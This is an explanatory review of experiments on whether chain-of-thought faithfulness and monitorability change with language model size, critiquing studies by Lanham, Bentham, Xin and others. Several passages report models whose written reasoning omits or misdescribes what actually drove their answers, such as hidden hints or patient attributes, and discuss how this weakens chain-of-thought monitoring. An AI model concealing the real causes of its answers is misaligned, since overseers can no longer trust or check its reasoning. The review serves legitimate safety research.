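# Designing experiments to test how chain-of-thought faithfulness scales with model size

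## What is chain-of-thought faithfulness, and why might it change with model size?

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Some models write one when prompted to think step by step, while developers train reasoning models to write one by default. The written steps often improve the answer, and people can read them as an account of how the model reached it. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the extent to which that account is accurate. Researchers disagree on whether faithfulness improves or worsens as models grow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports both a finding that faithfulness rises and then falls with size and a claim that larger models are generally more faithful.

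In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model with 175 billion parameters to add 264 and 964. In its written reasoning, the model split 964 into 900 and 64, added 900 to 264 to get 1164, then added 64 to get 1228. The arithmetic is correct, but checking it can't show whether the model actually reached 1228 that way.

The usual definition, which Lanham and colleagues quote from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The worked sum is plausible because it is roughly how a schoolchild would do it, but that isn't evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that every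 explanation loses some information about the process it describes, so researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computed 36 + 59. The model used a kind of table lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) alongside features that calculate the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. The model gave this description on request, after answering, so it is not strictly a chain of thought, but it shows how much a fluent description of a sum can differ from the actual computation.

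Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after it has internally settled on an answer. If the 175-billion-parameter model has computed 1228 by the time it finishes reading the question, its lines about 900 and 64 are post-hoc. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. The model might have split 964 into 900 and 64 internally, in which case the chain accurately describes a computation that was already finished. Reasoning that shapes the answer can also misdescribe how it did so.

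Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Papers count parameters differently. Qwen3 is a model family, a set of models in several sizes that one developer released together and trained by similar procedures. One of its large models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion, called its active parameters, for any one token (a word or piece of a word). One of its small models is named 0.6B, but *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) counts only 0.44 billion parameters because it leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.

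The stage of training also matters. A base model has only been pretrained, which teaches it to continue text. Post-training is any training after that, such as instruction tuning, distillation from another model, or reinforcement learning. Lanham and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but they suspected that base models might rely more on their own written steps, because pretraining rewards the most plausible continuation. For example, the most plausible continuation of "1174 + 64 =" is 1238, whatever the original question was.

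### Reliance, disclosure and monitorability

Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning, which they name as a key limitation. Most studies share this limitation, so they test something narrower than the definition of faithfulness. They often still call it faithfulness, which is one reason their conclusions are hard to compare.

Reliance is how much the final answer depends on the written steps. An experimenter can test it on the sum by changing 1164 to 1174 in the model's own chain and letting the model continue. If the model answers 1238, it used the altered step, and if it answers 1228, the answer came from somewhere other than that step.

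Disclosure is whether the chain mentions a factor known to have influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers 1228 to a question. Without editing the chain, the experimenter adds a note to the question saying that a mathematics professor thinks the answer is 1238, and the model now answers 1238. Because the note changed the answer, the test is whether the chain mentions the note.

Monitorability is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition by Guan and colleagues that Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. The monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain to make its prediction. For the sum, it might have to predict whether the model would still answer 1238 if the professor's note were removed.

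A chain can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the professor's note causes the model to make a mistake, writing 264 + 900 = 1174, then 1174 + 64 = 1238. Correcting the mistake changes the answer back to 1228, so the answer relies completely on the chain, but the chain doesn't disclose the note's influence. Bürger and colleagues found something similar in a difficult medical diagnosis task. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a chain, which rules out chains written to justify an answer the model already had. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the chains almost never mentioned either influence. Their explanation is that a chain can be necessary for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values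 into familiar units, while another factor affects the answer in a single internal step.

The reverse is easy to construct. A chain might open with "I will go with the professor's 1238" and then run through several lines of arithmetic. The chain reveals the professor's influence, but the experimenter can change the arithmetic without changing the answer.

Monitorability differs from both because it depends on the reader as well as the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models a piece of code, another model's reasoning about security flaws in it, that model's answer and the reference answer. The jury had to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the tested models, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while labelling everything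 correct would have scored 53%. In a separate experiment with hints from authorities, a monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the chain helped. If the monitor stays the same while the models under test grow, a falling score may mean that the chains became less informative or only that they became harder for that monitor to follow.

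None of the three amounts to full faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require that the steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on them, that the account include every critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. Reliance tests bear on the first two requirements and disclosure tests on the third, but a chain can do well on either kind of test and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

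### What growth could do to each of them

Faithfulness may decline with size because larger models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. A small model may need to write the intermediate result 1164 to reach the answer 1228, while a larger one can produce 1228 directly from the question and no longer needs the steps in between. Lanham and colleagues proposed this hypothesis, and their 2023 experiments found that larger models relied less on the chain on most tasks. The strongest form of the argument assumes nothing about how the model was trained. Each gain in what a model can work out internally leaves fewer questions that need a chain, so on any fixed list of questions, reliance on the chain should eventually fall.

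Models' internal activations also provide some evidence. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to recover a model's final answer before it had finished reasoning. The paper tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Probes recovered the answer at the start of the chain more accurately in larger models. However, the best probes for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed about equally well, so this is weak support for a steady trend across the whole range.

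Greater ability could also make larger models more faithful, because a model can depend on a step only if it can use that step correctly in what follows. A very weak model that has written 1174 + 64 may go on to write 1193, which is neither the true total nor the one its own chain implies. Larger models should avoid such errors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also argues that some problems will require the chain however good the model gets. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

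Xin, an independent researcher, tested this on 25 open-weight models with a puzzle in which four letters change places in four boxes. Each step has one correct result, so if an error is planted in a model's reasoning, exactly one final answer follows from it. The smallest Qwen3 models gave that answer 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter ones 97–100%. Much of that rise reflects competence, since a model has to be able to track the letters to carry the error through. When Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been right up to the edit, the smallest models followed the error in only 39–44% of cases, and the rate still rose with size. The effect is large, although the puzzle is artificial and the models are small by current standards.

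Neither argument covers the professor's note. Mentioning an influence is a different skill from using a step, and ordinary training may not improve it. As Korbak and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer rewards reasoning only for helping to reach a correct answer. On this view, how well a larger model reports influences depends mainly on what its training rewarded, and less on its size. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared Qwen3 models of 4 and 235 billion parameters on questions with planted cues. They scored how well a monitor could tell from the chain whether the cue had changed the answer, using a measure that penalises both missed influences and false alarms. Both models scored 35%. After training that rewarded chains from which a monitor could predict the model's behaviour,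 the small model reached 61% and the large one 70%. Size therefore made no difference before this training, but the larger model gained more from it. Similarly, Xin reports that *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers twelve open-weight reasoning models, found training method and model family to be better predictors than parameter count of whether a chain acknowledges a hint.

These predictions can all be true at once on different tasks. In Xin's data, the share of two-swap puzzles that post-trained Qwen3 models solved without writing any steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. With four or more swaps, no capable model did better than chance without the steps. So larger models depended less on the chain for short problems but still needed it for long ones. Similarly, when Lanham and colleagues set sums of up to sixteen numbers, a model of a given size relied on its chain more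 for harder sums than for easier ones.

As models grow, a given task can therefore pass through three stages: too hard for the model to use a chain of thought well, solvable only with one, and solvable without one. Whether a study finds that reliance on the chain rises or falls with size depends partly on which stages its tasks cover, so task difficulty is a confounder in any comparison of sizes. Disclosure of what influenced the answer doesn't have to follow the same pattern. A note in the prompt can change an answer without any long computation, so a model may rely heavily on its reasoning steps and still not mention the note.

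### Why the answer matters, and what a study needs

Korbak and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that developers should monitor chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. They say this might work because models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and often do so on easier ones too. They consider the tendency on easier tasks less dependable, and they warn that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it internally. If larger models rely less on written reasoning in tasks where misbehaviour would be dangerous, monitoring will become less effective as models grow. If they still rely on it for hard tasks, monitoring will remain useful for misbehaviour that requires long planning, although Korbak and colleagues leave open whether all of the most serious harms require such planning.

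This is already a practical concern. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Successive commercial models can differ in training as well as size, so a drop between two of them doesn't show which difference caused it.

An experiment that could show it has to meet five requirements:

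1. It measures faithfulness in several ways that stay comparable across sizes, because, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues, no single test detects every kind of failure.
2. It gives each model tasks that are about equally hard for that model, since a sum that is trivial at one size may be out of reach at another.
3. It compares models that their developers trained on similar data by similar procedures, so that size is the main difference between them.
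4. It separates post-training from size, for example by testing the base and the post-trained version of each model.
5. It includes enough sizes to tell a trend from noise.

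## What did the first scaling studies find, and what did they leave open?

The claim that larger models reason less faithfully comes mostly from one experiment, which Lanham and colleagues published in July 2023. A 2024 replication partly reproduced the pattern but showed that much of it depended on how the experiment scored weak models. Both studies are now dated, since they tested models that wrote short reasoning when prompted and had not been trained to reason at length. The measure both studies used also has problems unrelated to the age of the models.

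### One family from 810 million to 175 billion parameters

Lanham and colleagues began with a single 175-billion-parameter model and found that its reliance on its chain of thought varied greatly between tasks. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They then asked whether a smaller model might rely on its chain where this one didn't.

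To find out, they used a family of proprietary models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned all of them as assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The eight multiple-choice tasks were:

- ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA, which contain school science questions
- AQuA, which contains algebra word problems
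- LogiQA, which contains logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam
- MMLU, the exam covering many subjects
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best continuation of a text
- TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions

The researchers had each model answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought, and measured how often the two answers agreed, which is called the same-answer rate. A high rate means that the chain rarely changed the answer, which they took as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. They chose this measure because cutting chains short or inserting mistakes into them at every model size would have taken too much computing power.

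They justified the shortcut by noting that it predicts the results of the fuller tests well, including how those tests rank the eight tasks. But that ranking compares tasks within the 175-billion-parameter model. To support a claim about scaling, the shortcut must also rank models of different sizes correctly, which they didn't check.

On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On most tasks, the share of answers that stayed the same rose steadily between those two sizes. On six tasks (all except AQuA and LogiQA), the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest share of any model, so the curve across model sizes looks like a V.

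Lanham and colleagues gave a different explanation for each side of the V. They argued that models above 13 billion parameters can increasingly answer without the chain, and suspected that smaller models can't yet use a chain properly, since writing one improved their accuracy little or not at all. They concluded that a model's reasoning seems to be faithful only when the model is capable enough at the task but not too capable. As support, they noted that on four of the eight tasks, the model size that gained the most accuracy from the chain also had the lowest same-answer rate, though a pattern found in only half the tasks is weak evidence.

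They also ran the experiment on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. The models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. The same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and at any size it was higher for the easier sums.

The sums did not produce a V, however, possibly because the researchers left out the two smallest models, which didn't reliably reply with a whole number. The answer format may also matter. A model that can't do a sum will often produce two different wrong numbers, which the measure counts as reliance on the chain, while a model that can't do a multiple-choice question may pick the same letter twice, which counts as ignoring the chain.

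### A replication with open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the multiple-choice experiment with three families of models that anyone can download:

- Llama 2, from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, post-trained with RLHF
- FLAN-T5, from Google, in five sizes from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, plus the related 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2, all post-trained to follow instructions
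- Pythia DPO, in six sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, post-trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers

They used the same eight tasks and the same measure. For a model $M$ and a set of questions $D$, the same-answer rate is

$$U(M,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{NoCoT}(M,x)=\mathrm{CoT}(M,x)\big]$$

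Here $\mathrm{NoCoT}(M,x)$ is the option model $M$ chooses for question $x$ when it answers directly, and $\mathrm{CoT}(M,x)$ is the option it chooses after a chain of thought. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Dividing the total by $|D|$, the number of questions, gives the share of questions on which they match, which Bentham and colleagues call "unfaithfulness".

The Pythia DPO models produced a V-shaped curve. Averaged over the eight tasks, their same-answer rates from the smallest model to the largest were 98%, 82%, 88%, 24%, 29% and 30%. The lowest rate came at 1 billion parameters, so the low point is not specific to 13 billion.

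A bigger problem is that none of these models could do the tasks. On seven of the eight, every Pythia DPO model scored between 14% and 30% without a chain, while guessing would score 20–25%. Lanham and colleagues explained the V by proposing that models first become able to use a chain and then stop needing it. That explanation can't apply to a family of models that never did much better than guessing.

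On the eighth task, TruthfulQA, the smallest model scored 100% with the options in their original order and 26% after the researchers shuffled them. Evidently the correct option originally came first and the model always chose the first option. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, even though it hasn't worked out the answer in advance.

The low point of the V is just as doubtful. On AQuA, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought only 7% of the time, which by this measure is the strongest reliance on a chain in the replication's main results. But two random guesses among AQuA's five options would agree 20% of the time. Most likely, the model favoured one letter when answering directly and a different one after reasoning.

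When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, using the same new order with and without a chain of thought, that model's rate on AQuA rose to 42%. This change was enough to remove the V. Across all eight tasks, the family's average rates became 99%, 99%, 85%, 36%, 32% and 29%, with no upturn at the end.

The Llama 2 models could do most of the tasks, and their results look more like the right-hand side of the original curve. The average same-answer rate was 59% at 7 billion parameters, 60% at 13 billion and 65% at 70 billion, while average accuracy without a chain of thought rose from 48% to 51% to 60%. The direction matches what Lanham and colleagues found, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

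The FLAN results show no clear trend, with averages between 50% and 61%, and some of them look wrong. For ARC Easy, the paper's table lists identical accuracies and same-answer rates for the FLAN-T5 models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters, and the accuracies are close to chance. Yet the 2.85-billion-parameter model scored 65% on ARC Challenge, which is meant to be harder. This looks like a mistake in running the models or compiling the table.

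### Why the corrected measure follows accuracy

Bentham and colleagues wanted to remove the effect of favoured letters. They had each model answer every question directly a second time with the options in a different order, and counted how often it chose the same letter:

$$N(M,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{NoCoT}(M,x)=\mathrm{NoCoT}(M,\tilde{x})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the question with its options shuffled. The normalised measure, $U/N$, divides how often the model's answer letter stays the same when a chain of thought is added by how often it stays the same when the options are shuffled.

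Three invented models, each answering questions with four options, show how the ratio behaves:

| Invented model | Same answer with and without a chain ($U$) | Same letter after shuffling ($N$) | Ratio ($U/N$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Is nearly always right | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 |

The correction works for the first model, which no longer gets the worst possible score for always choosing A. It now scores the same as the random guesser, which seems right because neither is answering the question.

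The problem arises with the third model, which picks the correct option wherever the shuffle puts it. That option lands on its old letter about a quarter of the time, so $N$ falls to about 0.25, and dividing by it makes the ratio nearly four times the same-answer rate. The normalisation itself therefore raises the score as accuracy improves.

This happens even if the same-answer rate doesn't change. Suppose two models both have a rate of 60%. The weaker one tends to pick certain letters whatever the options say, and it repeats its letter after 80% of shuffles, which gives a ratio of 0.75 (60/80). The more capable one chooses by the content of the options and repeats its letter after 30% of shuffles, which gives a ratio of 2 (60/30). The second model looks much less faithful, even though chain-of-thought changed both models' answers equally often.

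The paper's figures fit this account. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, larger models more often kept the same answer and less often kept the same letter, so $N$ fell with size. On ARC Easy, the same-answer rate was 100% for the smallest Pythia model and 92% for the largest Llama 2 model. Pythia's ratio should be close to 1, because it nearly always picks the same letter. Llama's must be above 2, because a model that is right 92% of the time can't often repeat a letter after a shuffle. The order of the two models reverses, although their chains haven't changed.

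Bentham and colleagues report that the V-shaped pattern disappears after normalisation and that unfaithfulness drops for small models. $N$ is never more than 1, so dividing by it can't lower any model's score. The small models' scores can only drop relative to those of the larger models, which rise.

They also measured how closely each version follows accuracy, using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for. Accuracy accounted for almost none of the variation in the original measure (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the normalised one (R² = 0.74).

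The original measure is related to accuracy, although the first figure could suggest otherwise. As accuracy increases, the rate goes down and then up, which a straight line can't capture. The rate is high both for weak models that repeat a letter and for strong models that are right both times.

The second figure doesn't come from the ratio alone. The researchers also tested a version without a ratio, in which they presented the options in one order without a chain of thought and in a different order with one, then counted how often the model chose the same option. Accuracy accounted for even more of the variation in this version (R² = 0.86). To choose the same option in both orders, a model has to identify it by its content, which a model that can answer the question correctly will usually do. The researchers acknowledge the drawback that the order and the chain of thought change at the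 same time.

They concluded that researchers should be cautious about judging faithfulness by how often a chain changes the answer, and should not assume that a more accurate model's chains are less faithful. The invented models support both conclusions, because a correlation this strong would appear even if capable models described their reasoning perfectly. The correlation therefore can't show that their reasoning is post-hoc.

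### How researchers interpreted the decline

In a forum post that accompanied the original paper, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the researchers wrote that faithfulness decreased with model size on most tasks. Sam Bowman, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with that summary in the comments. He thought the results didn't clearly show a decline, only "less affirmative evidence for faithfulness at larger model sizes", partly because of how the measure works.

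Bowman accepted that, on a given task, deleting the chain makes less difference to a larger model's answer. He therefore no longer found it convincing to claim that large models need their chains on these tasks. But he did not see this as evidence that the chains misdescribe how the models reason. The tasks each have one correct answer, and larger models find it more often, so a measure that can show faithfulness only when a model makes mistakes will work less well for larger models.

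The original paper's figures for ARC Easy, a set of easy science questions, show how severe this is. The 175-billion-parameter model got 96% right both with and without a chain. Because at most 4% of its answers were wrong in each condition, the two answers must have matched at least 92% of the time, whatever role the chain played. That left the measure almost no room to detect reliance on the chain. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model scored 28% without a chain and 43% with one. Those scores impose no minimum on how often the answers matched, so the measure had plenty of room to detect reliance.

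Another commenter suggested treating performance as a confounder and comparing models at equal performance. Bowman agreed that performance was a confounder but doubted that this adjustment would be enough, because the measure gets noisier as performance improves. He preferred using different measures or tasks, and suggested that inserting mistakes into the reasoning of models of every size "would clarify things a bit". Xin's 2026 letter puzzle is a test of that kind.

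Another suggestion was to compare models of different sizes at points in training where they predict text equally well. Bowman asked why that comparison mattered, since "scale" in safety discussions is usually shorthand for the best model a developer can train. His question was reasonable, because someone deciding whether to monitor a new model needs to know how much it depends on its chain of thought, whether the cause is its size or its ability. But isolating the effect of size still requires comparing models of equal ability.

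A later essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, also argues that larger models find more problems easy, and that a chain of thought they don't need can still be accurate. It criticizes tests that insert mistakes into the chain, comparing them to making someone say that the French speak Italian and then letting them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. A person who says "French" contradicts the earlier statement but tells the truth. This criticism doesn't apply to the same-answer measure, which only removes the chain, so the point about easy problems is the better objection to the scaling result.

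Readers also disagreed about what to do if the decline is real. The forum post suggested using smaller models where faithful reasoning matters most. One commenter objected that people will mostly use the best model available, and that the largest models are the most likely to deceive in dangerous ways. One of the researchers replied that people will also give better models harder tasks, and that on some of the addition problems faithfulness hadn't started to fall even in the largest models.

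That reply is plausible, but the addition results support it only weakly. According to the paper, the same-answer rate rose with size on every addition task, so it must have risen at least slightly even on the hardest sums. On very hard sums, a low rate could mean either that the chain led the model to the right answer or that the model gave two different wrong answers. We would need the accuracy with and without a chain to distinguish these cases.

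### What neither study could separate

- Size and ability. Every model got the same questions, so the larger models also found them easier. Neither study can say whether reliance would still fall with size if the questions were equally hard for each model.
- An unnecessary chain and an inaccurate one. The same-answer rate can show that a model didn't need its chain, but it contains no information about whether the chain describes the model's internal reasoning. Bentham and colleagues suggest looking inside the model: locate the parameters that store the knowledge behind a written step, alter them, and see whether the answer suffers more than it does after altering random parameters.
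- Size and post-training. Neither study compared base models with their post-trained versions. The three families in the replication also had different kinds of post-training and covered mostly different ranges of size, so a difference between Pythia and Llama 2 could come from either.
- Size and the way the researchers ran the models. To fit Llama 2 70B and FLAN-UL2 on a single graphics processor, Bentham and colleagues stored their parameters at reduced numerical precision. They note that such models usually perform similarly to the full versions, but they don't show that reliance on the chain is unaffected.
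- Weakness and a habit of choosing certain letters in the original family. The smaller models in the 2023 study may have had no such habit, in which case the left arm of their V needs another explanation. Bentham and colleagues couldn't check, because those models are proprietary.

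## How can a study measure whether the answer depends on the written steps?

The same-answer rate compares a full chain with no chain at all, so it can't show which steps matter. Finer tests interfere with the chain partway through, by cutting it short, planting an error in it, or erasing the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights. These tests can work well on a single model, but comparing models of different sizes is harder because small and large models may react differently to the interference itself.

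### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues had their 175-billion-parameter model write 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They then asked the model for an answer with none of the chain, with only the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full chain, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it.

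To summarise the results, they plot how often the answer already matches the final one against how much of the chain remains, and take the area over the curve. With straight lines between the points, the score for a chain of $n$ sentences is

$$\mathrm{AOC}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{m_{k-1}+m_k}{2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the share of runs in which the model gives the same answer after the first $k$ sentences as after the whole chain. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a higher score means the answer relies more on the written steps.

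Take an invented chain for 264 + 964, with several runs at each cut:

| Sentences kept | Last sentence kept | Runs that answer 1228 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 30% |
| 1 | 964 is 900 plus 64. | 40% |
| 2 | 264 plus 900 is 1164. | 70% |
| 3 | 1164 plus 64 is 1228. | 100% |
| 4 | So the answer is 1228. | 100% |

The averages of neighbouring rows are 0.35, 0.55, 0.85 and 1.00. Their mean is about 0.69, so the area over the curve is 0.31.

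To score a whole task, Lanham and colleagues average the scores for each chain length, weighting each length by how common it is. Their model scored 0.44 on AQuA's algebra problems and 0.02 on ARC Easy. Its second-highest score was 0.26 on LogiQA, where writing a chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a model can evidently rely on a chain that hardly helps it.

Chain length affects the score too. If the answer appears only in the last sentence and the model can't guess it earlier, a three-sentence chain scores 0.83 and a six-sentence chain scores 0.92. If larger models write longer chains, they could score higher for that reason alone. Comparing chains of equal length removes this effect.

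On multiple-choice questions, truncation has the same problem as the same-answer rate. A weak model that always picks A scores the same as a strong model that can answer correctly without the written steps. *Reasoning Theater* left GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, out of its comparison of sizes because the smaller models defaulted to particular answer choices. Asking for a free-form answer removes the preference for letters but not the guessing, and guesses that change from one truncation point to the next look like reliance on the written steps. To measure the guessing, researchers can sample the answer several times from the complete chain and check how often the answers differ.

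Some models also answer poorly when their reasoning is interrupted. *Reasoning Theater* forced early answers by inserting the marker that ends a model's reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer. In the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, probes of the internal activations predicted the final answer much better than these forced answers did. The paper suggests that the abrupt ending produced text unlike what the small models normally write. A truncation test would wrongly count the resulting changes in the answer as reliance on the missing sentences.

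A partial remedy is to show every model a few examples of interrupted reasoning followed by an answer. Researchers should also report unusable outputs separately, because they don't always become less common as models get larger. When Xin edited chains in the letter puzzle, 6% of runs gave no usable answer in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 54% in the 3-billion one and 13% in the 8-billion one. Counting those failures as changed answers would create a peak at the 3-billion model that had nothing to do with reliance on the written steps.

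### Planting a mistake

In their second test, Lanham and colleagues had a pretrained model rewrite one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake. They discarded everything after that sentence and let the model under test continue. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model under test then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

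On all eight tasks, the area over the curve was higher than in the truncation test, ranging from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA. This makes sense because a mistake pushes the model towards a different answer, while truncation only removes information. The researchers judged that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake. The rest may have given the model no reason to change its answer, which would lower the area over the curve.

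The bigger difficulty for a scaling study is that capable models can notice the mistake. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, which are school arithmetic problems in words. In one condition they changed the result of an equation, and they compared accuracy with and without the change on 100 problems. These are the results for the eight models whose developers disclose their size:

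| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy, correct start | Accuracy, planted error | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3B | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 95% | 39% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| Ministral 8B | 8B | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B (17B active) | 99% | 94% | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B (22B active) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 675B (41B active) | 97% | 89% | 8 |
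| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685B (37B active) | 98% | 92% | 6 |

The loss in accuracy falls sharply between 8 and 109 billion parameters. The four largest models differ by only a few points, too little to rank them on 100 problems. Aravindan and Kejriwal also fit a line to their results and found that robustness (accuracy with the error divided by accuracy without it) rises by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in size. I trust the table more than the slope, because they had to estimate the sizes of the closed models and say they can't vouch for those estimates.

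The models' continuations suggest that an answer can survive an inserted mistake because the model corrects it, not because the model ignores the written steps. An inserted-mistake test treats any unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, and on that reading these figures would show reliance on the steps falling sharply with size. In one problem, the inserted mistake gave a character $89 instead of $33. Gemini 3 Flash called the $89 a typo, recalculated $33 and reached the right total. Its answer was the same as without the mistake, but it may well have depended on the corrected step it had just written. Mistral Large also recalculated the figure, without identifying the mistake. GPT-4o mini, given a sum of 54 that should have been 56, carried the 54 through to a wrong answer.

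Researchers can control for this by reading the continuation and separating open corrections from cases where the model returns to the right answer without writing a correction. They can also plant errors that are hard to recompute. The error in the running example is easy to catch, because a model can check 1174 against 264 + 900 in a single step. Xin, by contrast, replaced the whole arrangement of letters with a different valid one, so a model could recover only by redoing every earlier swap. No model returned to the true sequence in more than 6% of runs, and Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did so in at most 2%. Xin argues that this is compatible with Aravindan and Kejriwal's result, since larger models can become better both at fixing errors they can check and at using steps they can't check.

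Weak models distort the test in the opposite direction, because their errors can be mistaken for reliance on the written steps. After Xin's edits, the smallest Qwen3 base model followed the planted step in 16% of runs, returned to the true sequence in 4%, went wrong in some other way in 77% and gave no usable answer in 3%. If every answer except the correct one counted as reliance, this model would score 96%, nearly as high as the 14-billion-parameter model, which followed the edit in 97% of runs. A study can avoid this problem by counting only the answer that the edit implies as reliance.

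### Measuring the change in confidence

A planted error can make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this using logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. They take the margin between the correct answer's logit and that of its strongest rival. They then corrupt one step, delete everything after it and measure the margin again. Their score is the percentage drop:

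$$\mathrm{NLDD}=100\times\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Each $LD$ is a margin divided by $S$, the typical spread of that model's logits. If $LD$ falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues include $S$, an adjustment for spread, to make models comparable, but it is constant within each model, so it cancels out of the formula. The remaining division by the clean margin can itself create a trend with model size. A drop of 3 gives a score of 75 if the clean margin was 4, but 25 if it was 12. If larger models start out more confident, they will look less reliant on the written steps after the same drop. Reporting $LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}$ without the final division would avoid this problem and keep the adjustment for spread.

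A large drop in the margin could also come from the missing steps, because the clean margin is measured on a complete chain while the corrupted chain is both wrong and incomplete. A small drop is ambiguous too because, as the researchers acknowledge, the steps before the corrupted one may already have been enough to reach the answer. Measuring the margin on a chain that is cut at the same place but not corrupted would separate the effect of the error from the effect of the deletion.

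The study's three models all have between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to reveal a trend with size, but the results show how much models of similar size can differ. In the paper's tables for PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84, Llama 3.1 scored 21 and Gemma 2 scored −52, though all three answered at least 99% correctly. Someone comparing models from different families could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of size.

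Ye and colleagues also had to avoid edits that looked unnatural, so they kept an edit only if it didn't raise the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a model, beyond a set ratio. But they calculated perplexity with the model under test. A larger model may assign "15 × 2 = 32" a lower probability than a smaller one does, so the filter could leave each model with a different set of errors.

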